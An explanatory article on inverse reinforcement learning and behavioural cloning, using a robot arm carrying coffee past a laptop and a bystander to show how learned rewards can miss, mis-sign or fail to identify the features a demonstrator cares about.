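# Inferring missing features of a learned policy from limited human demonstrations

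## How a learned policy comes to ignore something people care about

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recorded examples of somebody performing it. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to describe. Driving is the standard example. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed some of the things a driver trades off, from following distance and pedestrians to a slight preference for the middle lane. They admitted that they could drive well but could not confidently specify how much each consideration should count.

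A recording of a demonstration shows what the person did but not why, so a system trained on it can reproduce the motions without accounting for something the person was watching the whole time. A feature is a measurable aspect of a situation, such as the distance to a pedestrian. A missing feature is one that the person relies on but the learned system does not use correctly.

Finding a missing feature is hardest when examples are scarce, as they usually are. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model of route preferences built from 110 million Google Maps trips, but someone teaching a robot arm in their kitchen will give it perhaps ten examples.

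### A cup of coffee, a laptop and a bystander

A robot arm has to carry a full cup of coffee across a table. An open laptop sits on the table and a person sits nearby (the bystander, to keep them apart from the demonstrator who teaches the arm). Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use this task in simulation, with a seven-jointed arm and four features that matter:

- cup tilt, measured by how well the gripper's upright axis lines up with true vertical, so that 1 means a level cup and 0 a cup on its side
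- height above the table
- horizontal distance to the laptop
- horizontal distance to the person

Horizontal distance is the right measure here because coffee spilled from any height above the laptop can land on it. A cup directly above the keyboard has a laptop distance of zero however high the arm holds it, whereas straight-line distance would rate a cup held high above the keyboard as fairly safe. Someone has to make a choice like this for every feature, and a poor choice can hide what the demonstrator cares about.

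A *state* describes the situation at one instant: the arm's joint angles and the positions of the cup, the laptop and the bystander. An *action* is what the arm does next, such as turning each joint slightly. A *policy* is a rule that maps what the arm observes to a single action or to probabilities over several actions. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions, and a *demonstration* is a trajectory in which a person performs the task, often by taking hold of the arm and guiding it. A *reward* is a number for how well a state suits the demonstrator.

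### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe collecting demonstrations, choosing a model such as a neural network, choosing a loss that measures how far the model's action is from the person's, and adjusting the model until the loss is small. In the coffee task, every recorded instant becomes a training pair of the state and the movement the demonstrator chose. The method returns only a policy. Its best-known weakness is that small errors accumulate and carry the arm into states that no demonstration covered.

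Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the demonstrator is pursuing some objective and searches for the reward that would make the demonstrations optimal, or nearly so. A planning algorithm then computes a policy from that reward. Gammelli and colleagues compare IRL with behavioural cloning using the example of a drive across a city. A cloned policy might learn to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the expert never visited. IRL might instead infer that the expert prefers faster roads with fewer stop signs, a preference that can be applied to any street map.

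Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, also argue that a cloned policy learns which actions go with which situations but not why the behaviour is desirable, so it works only under the conditions it was trained in. A learned reward can carry over to new situations, but if the reward is wrong, a planner will competently pursue the wrong goal there too.

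With hand-picked features, IRL produces a short list of weights, so a zero beside "distance to the person" is easy to see. The zero may be wrong, however, and a feature that was never on the list has no weight to inspect. A cloned network may have millions of unlabelled parameters, so the practical way to learn whether it uses the bystander's position is to move the bystander and watch how the arm responds.

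### Scoring a path

Much of the work on this problem assumes a linear reward. Write φ(s) for the list of feature values in state s, and w for the reward weights, one number per feature. Then

R(s) = w·φ(s),

which means: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. A positive weight makes more of the feature better, a negative weight makes it worse, and a zero weight makes it irrelevant. Adding up φ(s) over all the states of a trajectory τ gives its feature count, φ(τ), and the reward of the whole trajectory is w·φ(τ). The feature count of a policy is the total it produces on average.

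In this invented example, every feature runs from 0 to 1 and we measure the arm at five instants. On a direct path, its distances to the person are 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5, and 0.9, which add up to 3.0. On a wide path, they are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8, and 0.9, which add up to 4.0, but this path brings the cup nearer the laptop.

| Feature | Demonstrator's weight | Count, direct path | Count, wide path |
|---|---|---|---|
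| Cup tilt (1 = level) | 0.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Height above table | −0.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Distance to laptop | 0.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Distance to person | 0.6 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Total reward | | 5.9 | 6.3 |

This demonstrator prefers the wide path, by 0.4.

The learner does not know the weights. Abbeel and Ng's contribution was to show how far it can get without them. Under a linear reward, the value of a policy depends on its behaviour only through its feature counts. Let μ(π) be the counts of the learned policy and μ_E those of the expert, and suppose the two lists lie within a distance ε of each other. Then for every possible w of length at most 1,

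|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

So a policy that matches the expert's feature counts earns almost the expert's reward, whatever the expert's weights are. (Abbeel and Ng also discount later states, which is unnecessary in a task this short.) Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats until the margin falls below ε. They acknowledge that the procedure may not recover the true reward.

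The guarantee covers only the listed features. Abbeel and Ng also allow for a true reward with a remainder that those features cannot express, and they show that the loss then grows at most in proportion to the remainder's largest value. This bound is useful when the remainder is small. But if the coffee list omits distance to the person, the remainder reaches 0.6 in a single state, as much as a perfectly level cup contributes, and the bound is too loose to rule out an arm that brushes the bystander's sleeve.

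### Allowing for human error

People do not always take the path they like best. They get tired, or they misjudge a distance. The usual way to allow for this is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, in which people choose a trajectory with probability

P(τ) ∝ exp(β w·φ(τ)).

The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the demonstrator's choice follows the reward. At zero they pick at random, and at large values they almost always pick the best path. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) derives the exponential form by choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy among the many distributions over paths that reproduce the demonstrated feature counts. This avoids adding preferences beyond those needed to match the counts. Paths with equal reward have equal probability, and better paths are exponentially more likely.

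Suppose the two coffee paths are the only options. The wide path scores 0.4 higher, so the odds in its favour are exp(0.4β) to 1. At β = 1 the odds are about 1.49 to 1, a probability of 60%. The probability rises to 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10. A demonstrator with β = 1 therefore sends the cup close past the bystander four times in ten, despite caring about the bystander exactly as much as the table shows. The formula depends only on the product of β and w, so doubling every weight and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged. Ziebart and colleagues' version in effect fixes β at 1, so the overall size of the weights takes the place of β.

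To fit the model, the learner compares the feature counts in the demonstrations with those the model predicts. It raises a feature's weight when the demonstrated count is higher than predicted and lowers the weight when the count is lower. Suppose the demonstrator takes the wide path in nine out of ten demonstrations. The average count is then 3.9 for distance to the person and 3.05 for distance to the laptop. A learner that starts with all weights at zero gives the two paths equal probability, so it predicts averages of 3.5 and 3.25. It raises the person weight and lowers the laptop weight until the model gives the wide path a 90% probability. At that point, the person weight is about 1.76 and the laptop weight is about −0.88.

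Every feature count now matches, and the model predicts the demonstrator's choices as well as any model could. Yet the laptop weight has the wrong sign. The demonstrator wanted the cup kept away from the laptop and tolerated the detour for the bystander's sake. Send the bystander home and this reward steers the coffee towards the keyboard. The tilt weight, meanwhile, is still zero, because both paths kept the cup level. (A real learner compares the demonstrations with a much larger set of alternatives, some of which spill the coffee, so it would probably get tilt right. The trouble with the laptop goes away only if the alternatives, or further demonstrations, separate the two distances.)

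It is hard to tell from a model's fit to real data whether its feature list is complete. Ziebart and colleagues applied their model to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, describing each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and numbers of left and right turns. On 7,403 test trips, the model's best guess shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. A baseline that used only expected travel time reached 72.4%, so the extra features helped. But the model's guess agreed with the driver over at least 90% of the distance on only 53% of trips. Some of the remaining disagreement is surely noise, but some may come from things the drivers knew and the 22 counts left out, such as roadworks, and a matching score does not separate the two.

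### Four ways a feature goes missing

**Nobody recorded the feature.** Suppose the equipment logs the joint angles, the cup, the table and the laptop, but not the bystander, who sits sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Two demonstrations then start from identical recorded states, but one bends left and the other bends right, even though the demonstrator is consistent. Rawat and Rust describe how economists deal with the same situation by assuming that the decision maker sees more of the state than the analyst does, so that a deterministic choice looks random from outside. Here, the unrecorded feature is distance to the person. Unless some other logged quantity happens to indicate where the bystander sat, neither reanalysis nor a hundred more demonstrations on the same equipment will recover this feature, and somebody has to add a sensor such as a camera.

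**A reward can omit a feature that the dataset records.** *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar task, in which an arm delivers a coffee mug and 19 numbers describe the state, including the human's position. An engineer could take such data and write a reward from tilt, height and laptop distance without using the human's position. Bobu and colleagues point out that the choice of features limits which rewards a robot can learn, however flexible the function that combines them. Even a neural network cannot recover the human's position if its only inputs are tilt, height and laptop distance.

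In the invented example, without distance to the person as a feature, the two paths differ only in that the wide one runs closer to the laptop. The learner can still reproduce the demonstrator's choice of the wide path nine times out of ten by setting the laptop weight to about −4.4. That weight fits the choices perfectly, but it makes the policy strongly favor carrying coffee near the laptop.

Once somebody has thought of the missing feature, adding it is easy. They can use the saved data to compute the distance, then fit the reward again. Thinking of the feature is harder, and Bobu and colleagues hold that listing every relevant feature in advance is impossible for most real tasks. Learning the reward directly from the raw state avoids the list, but it takes many varied demonstrations, which a person teaching a robot arm at home cannot supply.

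A feature is **underspecified** when it is in the feature set but the demonstrations do not determine its weight. Suppose the bystander sat at the far end of the room all afternoon, so that every path scores about 4.5 on distance to the person. Whatever its weight, the feature then adds the same amount to every path, and that amount cancels out of the choice probabilities. A weight of 0.6 therefore fits the data as well as a weight of −0.6.

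Inattention can also leave a feature's weight undetermined. In an example from Merker and colleagues, a user teaching the arm to carry coffee is careful around the laptop but pays little attention to how close the mug comes to the human. They model this by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient, which is zero if the feature has no influence on the person's choices. Inattention is a worse problem than a distance that never varies, which leaves an uncertain estimate that a well-calibrated method will report as uncertain. If the distance varies but the demonstrator overlooks it, the learner can wrongly infer that the person doesn't care about it and estimate a weight near zero. Merker and colleagues therefore treat the estimate for such a feature as misleading and discard it.

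The feature is already in the model, so adding it again achieves nothing. New data helps if the distance varies and the demonstrator has it in mind. Merker and colleagues doubt that simply asking for more demonstrations is the best way to get such data, since the demonstrator has already struggled to provide it.

**The policy could use it, but relies on a stand-in.** Suppose the bystander sat directly behind the laptop in every demonstration. A policy that keeps clear of the laptop then keeps clear of the bystander as well, and it will pass any test drawn from the same recordings. Slide the laptop to the other end of the table and the arm sweeps past the bystander's chest. Distance to the laptop was a stand-in feature, correlated with the one the demonstrator used. (Researchers who study cloned policies know a version of this as causal confusion.)

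A policy is more likely to learn a stand-in for the feature people care about when the dataset is small. Hwang and colleagues observe that from one demonstration of the mug task, a robot could infer that it should stay close to the human, avoid the laptop, do both, or simply trace curved paths. In their experiments, each of five features can have a positive, negative or zero weight, which gives 242 possible preferences after excluding the all-zero case. The same scheme gives 80 preferences for the four coffee features. If the demonstrator picks the wide path over the direct one, 36 of those 80 are consistent with the choice. Nine of the 36 give the bystander zero weight and favor keeping the cup near the laptop.

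More demonstrations with the same seating plan would not stop the policy from relying on the stand-in. The remedy is to seat the bystander away from the laptop, so that a policy tracking the wrong one makes visible mistakes.

These cases overlap in practice. The laptop weight of −4.4 arose because one feature was left off the list and another feature stood in for it. It is still worth finding out where the problem started, because the remedies require very different resources, such as a new sensor, an afternoon of refitting, or more of the demonstrator's time. Those resources can be entirely wasted if the wrong remedy is chosen.

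### The order of the work

It makes sense to check first whether the demonstrations record the bystander's position and whether that position varies. If it was not recorded or never changed, no analysis of those demonstrations will show how much it matters. The next step is to test the policy by changing only the distance to the bystander and seeing whether the arm behaves differently.

An arm's failure to respond to the bystander does not show why the demonstrator passed close to them. A demonstrator with β = 1 who cares about the bystander still passes close four times in ten. A less noisy demonstrator might produce the same record because they were weighing a feature that is not on the list. Researchers need to distinguish these two explanations before they propose new features and rank them by how well they account for the demonstrations.

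A few demonstrations often fit two or three candidate missing features. The demonstrator then has to help by giving examples or answers for cases where the candidates predict different things. The remaining feature still needs testing on new table layouts before the robot arm carries hot coffee near people.

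## What demonstrations can and cannot reveal about the features a person uses

A reward weight is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, under stated assumptions. If a weight is not identifiable, more demonstrations of the same kind will not determine it, so it is worth checking before asking anyone for more. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, group together all the rewards that would produce exactly the same data. Demonstrations can identify a group but cannot single out one reward within it. An engineer can use any reward in the group if they all lead to the same arm path. But if only some lead to paths that keep the coffee away from the bystander, the engineer needs another assumption or another kind of data.

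### Changing the reward without changing the behaviour

If the reward is zero everywhere, every path is equally good, so any demonstration is optimal. This old objection to IRL is decisive if we assume only that demonstrators act optimally. The noisily rational model avoids the problem because it predicts random choice under a zero reward, and a person who takes the wide path nine times out of ten is plainly not choosing at random. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that the zero-reward example has given people the false impression that no reward is ever identifiable. An easy way to rule out the zero reward is to test whether the fitted model predicts choices better than random guessing.

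Rescaling is harder to get rid of, because the choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and w. This doesn't affect an arm that only plans the best path, but it matters when comparing two people, because someone who cares twice as much about every feature makes the same choices as someone who is twice as consistent. Most researchers fix β or the length of w and treat only the ratios between weights as meaningful. Measuring β separately requires a task whose reward is already known, such as one where an experimenter pays a set amount for each route. It also requires assuming that people are as careful with the coffee as they are in the paid task.

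Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here Φ is any function that gives each state a number, and the discount factor γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. With γ = 1, the intermediate terms along a path cancel, so the additions sum to Φ(last state) − Φ(first state).

Suppose Φ is the distance to the laptop, which is 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 along the direct path and 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 along the wide one. The step-by-step changes are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 on the direct path and −0.4, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 on the wide one. Both sum to zero, so if an engineer adds "movement away from the laptop" as a feature, the model predicts the same choices whether its weight is 100 or −100.

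Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal, so it does no harm to a planner, but it misleads anyone who reads the weights as a description of what the person cares about. One can detect shaping by computing a candidate feature's count on several alternative paths. If the count depends only on where the path starts and finishes, demonstrations cannot reveal the feature's weight until the demonstrator is free to choose where to finish.

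### Two rooms

Most trouble with real features has a plainer cause, which is that they vary together. Suppose a demonstrator carries coffee through a room with two possible routes. One has a feature count of 1 for distance to the person and 1 for distance to the laptop. The other has 3 and 3. Write w_P and w_L for the two weights and set β = 1. The log odds of taking the farther route are then

2w_P + 2w_L.

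The demonstrator takes the farther route 88% of the time, which corresponds to log odds of about 2. This implies that the two weights add up to 1, but any pair of weights with that sum fits the choices in this room perfectly.

In a second room, one route has a person distance of 1 and a laptop distance of 3, and the other has 3 and 1. The log odds of the route farther from the person are now 2w_P − 2w_L. Weights that agreed about the first room disagree here:

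| Weights (person, laptop) | Room 1: takes the route farther from both | Room 2: takes the route farther from the person |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 88% | 99.8% |
| (1, 0) | 88% | 88% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 88% | 50% |
| (0, 1) | 88% | 12% |

If the demonstrator again favours the person 88% of the time, the difference between the weights is also about 1, so w_P is about 1 and w_L is about 0. If β is unknown, these are the values of βw_P and βw_L, which still show that the demonstrator cares about the person and not the laptop. With only a handful of trips per room, both numbers would have wide error bars.

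In general, we can subtract one route's feature counts from the other's for each comparison and stack the differences as rows of a matrix, here (2, 2) and (2, −2). The weights are identifiable if the matrix's rank, the number of linearly independent rows, equals the number of features. Four coffee features therefore need at least four independent comparisons. The direct and wide paths in the original coffee example supply only one, so the weights could fit perfectly even though the laptop weight had the wrong sign.

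Varying the rooms can also provide evidence that a feature is missing from the list. Suppose an engineer leaves out distance to the person. In the first room alone, a laptop weight of 1 fits perfectly. Fitting both rooms would require 2w_L to equal 2 in the first and −2 in the second, so the best single weight is zero. That weight predicts 50% in each room, whereas the demonstrator's figure was 88%.

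But it appears only because the two distances were no longer linked in the second room. Suppose that in both rooms the route farther from the person also ran two units lower over the table. A model with features for laptop distance and height, but none for the person, would then fit both rooms exactly with a height weight of −1, so two rooms cannot rule out every feature that could stand in for distance from the person.

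Full rank can also be of little practical use when the observed frequencies are slightly off. Suppose the routes in the second room instead differ by (2, 1.8), so that the two distances still rise together but by slightly different amounts. The rank is 2, so the weights are identifiable. But if the observed frequency in the first room is 90% instead of 88%, the inferred weights change from (1, 0) to roughly (0.1, 1), which reverses the conclusion about what the demonstrator cares about. The same error with the original second room gives (1.05, 0.05).

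Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, make the same point about their own, more general equations and recommend checking the singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The ratio of the feature matrix's largest singular value to its smallest is 1 for the original pair of rooms and about 38 for the nearly redundant pair.

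A perfect demonstrator would reveal less than this noisy one. If they always took the route farther from the person, in both rooms, they would show only that w_P is larger than w_L in absolute size. Weights of (1, 0.9) and (1, −0.9) would both fit. A noisy person makes more mistakes when the stakes are small, so the frequency of mistakes indicates how large the stakes are. Skalse and colleagues prove a version of this for people who compare pairs of trajectories, showing that comparisons with Boltzmann noise leave less ambiguity than comparisons without noise. They warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. If the mistakes come from distraction, for example, their frequency does not depend on the stakes.

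### What changes when nobody supplies the features

The two-room calculation assumes the feature list is given, which is a problem when the aim is to find features missing from it. The alternative is to let the reward assign any number to each action in each state. Such a reward can represent a preference that nobody thought of, as long as the recorded state contains whatever the preference depends on. However, this approach introduces many more unknowns.

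Cao and colleagues work out how many. Let V(s) be the total discounted reward that the demonstrator can expect from state s onwards, including a bonus for varied behaviour that accounts for the noise in this version of the model. Then

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) V(s′),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s, and T(s′|s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. Unlimited demonstrations give π and T, but they give no information about V. Any choice of V produces a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly.

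On a grid of 100 squares with four moves per square, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The four probabilities in each square add up to one, so the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers and leaves 100 of the reward's numbers undetermined. The ambiguity arises because a person who moves right may like either the move itself or what lies to the right.

One way to separate the two is to observe the same person, with the same reward, in a second environment where the moves have different effects. The formula above then holds in both environments. Subtracting one version from the other removes the reward and leaves 400 equations in 200 unknowns, which are the values of V in the two environments. A change of discount factor can also work, for instance if the person is in more of a hurry on a second day.

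Cao and colleagues prove that if the two environments differ enough, either no reward fits both policies or exactly one does, up to an added constant. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the environments differ enough when shaping the reward one way in the first and another way in the second cannot give the same result. If no reward fits both policies, the person's objective may have changed, or the recorded state may lack something they were responding to.

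Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, test this condition by stacking the equations into a matrix and computing its rank. With |S| states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2|S| − 1. All 100 of their random examples, each with 18 states and five actions, had the required rank of 35. A 100-square grid also passed when moves went astray more often in one environment than in the other, as did a grid with identical dynamics and two discount factors.

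When engineers have to estimate the dynamics, a tiny error can make a matrix's rank appear high enough when it is too low. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a safety margin, which for four actions and γ = 0.9 requires the second-smallest singular value to exceed about 2.5 times the error in the estimated dynamics.

They also prove a negative result that applies to the coffee task. A variable is exogenous if its next value depends only on its current value, not on the action or the rest of the state. If the state contains such a variable, an unrestricted reward is not identifiable, however many demonstrators there are. A bystander who wanders about the kitchen ignoring the arm is exogenous.

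A robot arm can behave well without knowing everything the demonstrator cares about. A demonstrator might like the bystander to stand by the window, for example. The arm can't affect this, so no demonstration can reveal the preference, and the arm doesn't need to know it. The arm's movements do affect the distance between the cup and the bystander. In a grid with random wind, Rolland and colleagues found that the reward stayed unidentifiable however many experts they added, but with four experts the recovered reward still produced the optimal policy under new wind patterns. Producing the optimal policy is the more relevant standard for someone who wants safe behaviour rather than a complete account of the demonstrator's tastes.

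Knowing which features make up a reward can make it identifiable when an exogenous variable would otherwise prevent this. In a standard model of a firm's investment, with 400 states and random shocks to productivity, Rolland and colleagues computed a matrix rank of 552, but identifying an unrestricted reward would require 799. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features: sales, existing capital and investment. The enlarged matrix had a rank of 803, the full rank for that case, so the three weights were exactly identifiable.

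This is a strong argument for using features, but the theorem assumes that the list of features is right. If the list lacks distance to the person, the same identifiability test can pass and the method can return a unique but wrong set of weights.

#### Making do with one environment

A second environment is not always necessary. Kim and colleagues study tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the outcome of every action is certain and the reward does not change over time. The fixed length helps because nothing follows the last step, so a person's choice there reflects only the immediate reward.

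They first show that demonstrations from a single starting state reveal the total reward of every path up to a constant. The remaining problem is to divide each total among the individual steps. With γ = 1, the solution depends on a matrix that lists how often each path visits each state and action. This matrix must have full rank, as the matrix of feature differences had to in the two rooms.

That can fail on a chessboard, for example. Suppose a robot has to move one square up, down, left or right at every step and stop after exactly ten steps. It alternates between black and white, so every path from a given start visits the same number of black squares, and demonstrations can't reveal a bonus for visiting them. If the robot could also stand still, that number could differ between paths, and the bonus could affect which path a person demonstrates.

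For tasks in which every state and action is reachable from every other, Kim and colleagues prove that a long enough task reveals the whole reward, up to a constant, exactly when no number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. They also give a fast test for this condition. A single action that leaves the state unchanged, such as a robot arm pausing, is enough to meet it, so they advise a neuroscientist studying mice in a maze to let the mouse stay put.

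Kim and colleagues describe a world in which every action leads to a completely random state. Even if one state were worth 10 points more than all the others, a person's behaviour would not show it, because nothing they do affects how often they reach that state.

#### Moving to a new environment

A reward that explains behaviour in one kitchen may fail in another. Suppose a fast swing of the arm spills the coffee half the time. The demonstrator's willingness to swing depends on the average value of the two outcomes. If that average is −3, a spill might be worth −10 and a clean swing 4, or a spill might be worth 2 and a clean swing −8. Both rewards fit the demonstrations equally well. But in a kitchen with fuller cups, where the same swing always spills, the swing is worth −10 under the first reward and 2 under the second, so a robot using the second would be rewarded for spilling.

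Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen to essentially any reward that depends on where an action leads. When the new environment changes the probabilities of an action's outcomes in a given state, the old data do not constrain the expected reward for taking that action there. Rewards that depend only on the current state and action avoid this problem. Features such as "coffee on the keyboard", which an engineer defines once and measures the same way everywhere, also avoid it if the data determine their weights.

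Combining different kinds of data can help too, but Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds miss similar information when collected in a fixed environment. They suggest collecting data from several environments.

### Preferring simple rewards

When many rewards fit the demonstrations, an engineer can look for the simplest. In the first of the two rooms, the weights must add up to 1, which leaves infinitely many pairs. If the engineer also assumes that just one of the two features matters, the only pairs left are (1, 0) and (0, 1). These pairs are equally simple, but they lead to opposite behavior in the second room.

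In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) apply the idea to people whose reward changes during a task, for instance because they get thirsty. They assume, among other things, that such changes are rare. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, extending each period for as long as a single unchanging reward can explain it, then starting a new one. They prove that this finds a reward with the fewest possible switches, but the person's own reward may switch more often, and more than one reward may achieve the minimum.

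They tested the algorithm on a grid of 25 squares with 50 time steps and five true switches. Given the exact policy, it found all five. Given 8 million trajectories, it also found all five. With 1 million it found 3.5 on average, and with 200,000 it found 1.1. When data were short, the method erred towards a reward that was too simple. Someone looking for a missing feature should worry about exactly that error, because a preference for simplicity can remove a real feature as easily as a spurious one. (The test used rewards with a separate random number for each of 125 combinations of square and action, so a short feature list would need far less data.)

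Their other assumption, that the changing reward is a combination of a few unspecified features, is closer to the problem of missing features. They search for a sequence of rewards with the lowest rank, or in practice the lowest nuclear norm, a related quantity that is much easier to minimise. In the same grid, where the true features were being at home and being at the water, the method recovered both.

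As they acknowledge, infinitely many pairs of features can generate the same rewards. They therefore had to align the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them, and outside an experiment nobody has the true ones. In the coffee example, the method might correctly find that two features drive the demonstrator's choices without showing whether those features are the distances to the person and the laptop or the sum and difference of those distances. The method also relies on the weights changing over time. If they never change, the whole reward counts as one feature.

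### Preferences or mistakes

Everything so far has assumed a known formula that connects what people want to what they do. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann argue that when the formula is also unknown, observing behaviour and favouring simple explanations are not enough to infer what people want.

They split a person into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. Observers see only the resulting behaviour. The earlier demonstrator, who takes the route farther from the person 88% of the time in both rooms, may want distance from the person and choose fairly well, with weights of (1, 0) and β = 1. The demonstrator may instead want to get close to the person and be systematically bad at it, with weights of (−1, 0) and β = −1, or may have no preference and take that route out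 of habit.

Demonstrations in more rooms would not help. The reversed demonstrator behaves identically in every room because its two reversals cancel, like the signs when two negative numbers are multiplied. The habit can include a rule for every possible room, so it can also match the behavior in any new one. This is a different kind of problem from those above, which all assume a known planner.

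Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out these alternatives. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program. Any candidate pair of planner and reward generates the person's behaviour, so the program for the pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.

That shortest program can be turned into a reward that gives 1 for whatever action the person takes and 0 for any other, and paired with a planner that always picks the action with the largest immediate reward. This adds only a few lines, so the pair is almost as short as any pair can be. Reversing the signs in both parts takes a few more lines. A realistic account of a person also has to specify which actions were mistakes and why, which the behaviour alone does not require, so the true explanation is likely to be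 longer than these absurd ones.

The argument is sound, but people sometimes conclude too much from it. It rules out learning preferences from behaviour with no assumptions about the planner, but it does not show that the necessary assumptions are unusual. Assuming that people are usually better than chance at getting what they want is enough to dismiss the reversed demonstrator. Few engineers would hesitate to assume this, although, as Armstrong and Mindermann insist, nobody can derive even that from behaviour.

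Ordinary mistakes can be hard to distinguish from indifference to a feature. A person who forgot that the bystander was there and a person who doesn't mind hot coffee near the bystander can produce the same demonstrations, and assuming that the person does better than chance overall does not tell the two apart. Models that give each feature its own rationality coefficient address this, but they require further assumptions.

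Researchers have responded mainly by looking for weaker or more defensible assumptions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) acknowledges that the standard models of human behaviour are wrong in most applications and describes two lines of work. Some researchers add known human failings to the model by hand. Others, including Armstrong and Mindermann themselves and Shah et al., try to learn the planner from data.

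Knowing the reward for some tasks makes it possible to learn the planner. If an experimenter tells the demonstrator exactly what to aim for, any shortfall comes from the planner. This approach assumes that people make the same sort of mistakes when they pursue their own aims. Asking the demonstrator "did you mean to pass that close?" works similarly, and assumes that they know the answer and give it honestly.

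Another approach limits the size of demonstrators' mistakes without assuming a formula for them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit on how far each demonstrator might fall short of the best possible reward, then keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits.

In the second room, suppose the limit is an average loss of 0.3 per trip. Weights of (1, 0) pass, since choosing the worse route 12% of the time loses an average of 0.24. Weights of (−1, 0) fail, because the demonstrator would lose 1.76 per trip. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of remaining rewards. But a constant reward, which gives every action in every state the same value, is never ruled out, because nobody can lose anything under it. A limit that is too strict can also rule out the true reward, so the method still needs somebody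 to judge how good the demonstrators are.

### When the recording leaves something out

The results above also assume that the dataset contains everything the demonstrator was responding to. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Doctors prescribe treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. Because the dataset omits blood pressure, ordinary IRL infers that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly 25% of the time. An equally good explanation is that the doctors are always right and the dataset lacks the reason for their choices. Benac and colleagues point out that choosing between these explanations depends on whether one trusts the doctors or the record-keeping more.

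No reanalysis will recover the blood pressure. Sometimes, though, a policy can imitate the demonstrator successfully without it. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim worked out in 2020 when this is possible, using causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Consider this graph for the coffee task, where the equipment records the chair and the path but not the bystander:

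```
chair ──> bystander ──> near miss
chair ──> path ───────> near miss
```

Suppose a chair is on the left or right of a table with equal probability. A bystander sits in it 90% of the time and otherwise stands on the opposite side of the table. The demonstrator looks only at the chair and always passes the table on the side away from it, so near misses happen on 10% of trips. A cloned policy that takes the chair's position as input will do the same and have the same near-miss rate. Imitation works even though the unrecorded bystander affects the outcome, because the demonstrator doesn't use the bystander's position.

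If the demonstrator looks at the actual person and never passes them closely, the diagram also needs an arrow from the bystander to the path. In the data, the path goes opposite the chair 90% of the time and on the chair's side 10% of the time. Because the recording omits the bystander, a clone that reproduces those frequencies cannot distinguish the unusual trips from the rest. It passes the bystander closely on 18% of trips. Half of these occur when it takes the chair's side with the bystander seated, and half when it takes the other side with the bystander standing there. If the recording omits the chair as well, the figure rises to 50%.

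Copying the demonstrator's action probabilities given a set of recorded variables reproduces the demonstrator's results if two conditions hold. The policy must be able to see those variables when it acts, and the action and the outcome must be independent given those variables once the arrows leading out of the action are removed from the graph. In the original graph, holding the chair fixed is enough to make them independent. With the extra arrow, the bystander is a hidden common cause of the path and the near miss, and no recorded variable blocks that connection. Copying still works if a hidden variable influences only the path, as the tune the demonstrator was humming might.

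Kumor and colleagues continued this line of work in 2021, and Ruan and colleagues extended it in 2023 to imitation that uses a reward. The chair example suggests why a reward might help. A policy optimized to avoid near misses, using information about where people usually sit, would always pass opposite the chair and have near misses on 10% of trips, which is worse than the demonstrator but better than the 18% from faithful copying.

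Successful imitation does not reveal the missing feature. In the original graph, the clone performs as well as the demonstrator even though it ignores the bystander. It will keep performing well until someone moves the chair without the bystander moving too. The condition also depends on the graph being correct, and demonstrations alone do not show which arrows belong in it. The most direct check is to ask the demonstrator what they were watching.

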